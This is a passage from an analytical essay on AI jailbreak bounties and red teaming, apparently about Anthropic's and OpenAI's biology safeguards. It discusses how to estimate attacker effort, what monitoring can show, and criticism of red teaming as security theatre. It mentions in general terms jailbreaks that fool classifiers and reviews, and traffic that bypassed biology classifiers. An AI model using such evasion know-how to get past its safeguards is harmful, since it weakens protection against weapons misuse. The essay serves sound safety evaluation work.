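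This is more useful than a headline number of hours because it shows what the developer has to estimate. The researchers also suggest that a bounty could supply the testing after release, which would give bounties a continuing role. They would have red teamers search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as real users might. Contests often leave out account bans, so the researchers test these separately. Participants keep their accounts, but each time one would have been banned, the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account.

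Existing bounties don't fully meet the method's conditions. Clymer and colleagues say a developer should not train its safeguards on the red team's queries, except to patch weaknesses, because the safeguards might then work well only against the red team. Anthropic trains on the traffic from its standing programme, and it's unclear how much of that training counts as patching. The month allowed for repairs also looks optimistic for some jailbreaks, since Anthropic has admitted that fixes took longer than it hoped. Restricting the model would be quicker.

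The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Red teaming can improve the estimate of E(r), but experts still have to guess how many people would try and how long they would persist. The researchers say the method is difficult to apply when an attacker needs only a few requests or can act within days. It is therefore better suited to assessing the risk from a novice who spends months on a biological weapon than from a skilled hacker.

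### Evidence from real use

Monitoring could supply some of the missing numbers. Records of real use can show how many people try to get forbidden help, how persistent they are and what they ask for, none of which a contest can measure.

Monitoring is less reliable as proof that nobody has succeeded. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic reviewed recent use after Pliny's claim about Fable 5 and found no problems. That is some evidence, but a disguise that fools a classifier may also fool the review. Failed attempts should be easier to detect. Participants in the probe campaign made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, so a real attacker would probably have many requests blocked before succeeding, unless they bought a finished jailbreak.

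The lack of a known catastrophe is also weak evidence that safeguards work. Suppose five groups a year tried to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and each had a 2 per cent chance of success even without safeguards. The chance that none succeeded in a given year would still be about 90 per cent. Cyberattacks are much more common, so evidence about whether safeguards prevent them should accumulate faster.

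Real use can also reveal problems outside a bounty's scope, such as the contractor traffic that bypassed Anthropic's biology classifiers.

### Reassurance and publicity

Critics argue that red teaming can make a company look careful without making its products much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry practice and research and concluded that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on security theatre. They accepted that it may be valuable alongside other methods.

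*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that red teaming eases the fears of governments, investors and the public, and calls for research into the labour behind it, including that of volunteers at public events. Anthropic's demo, which at first offered no prize, is an obvious example of such volunteer work. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that AI companies support an image of responsible innovation by acknowledging a danger and then pointing to measures already under way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and is only a small part of what safety requires.

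Bounties are particularly open to this criticism because thousands of hours of testing and large prizes sound impressive to people who can't judge what they prove. Anthropic, for example, cited thousands of hours of testing during the Fable 5 dispute.

Practitioners have replied that good red teaming is broader than the critics suggest. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) accepts that some scepticism is healthy and describes tests that imitate real attacks on whole systems, not just models. That answers the complaint about narrowness for Microsoft's own work, but it is a much weaker defence of a bounty with eight fixed questions.

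Anthropic said its public demo served a safety purpose because the data would help it improve the method before using it in its products. The best support for this claim is that Anthropic published the unfavourable result and later redesigned its classifiers to correct the weakness.

OpenAI's biology bounties are harder to defend because, without published results, they give outsiders reassurance but no evidence. Before the next bounty opens, OpenAI could answer most of the criticism by stating which figures it will publish and what result would make it restrict the model.
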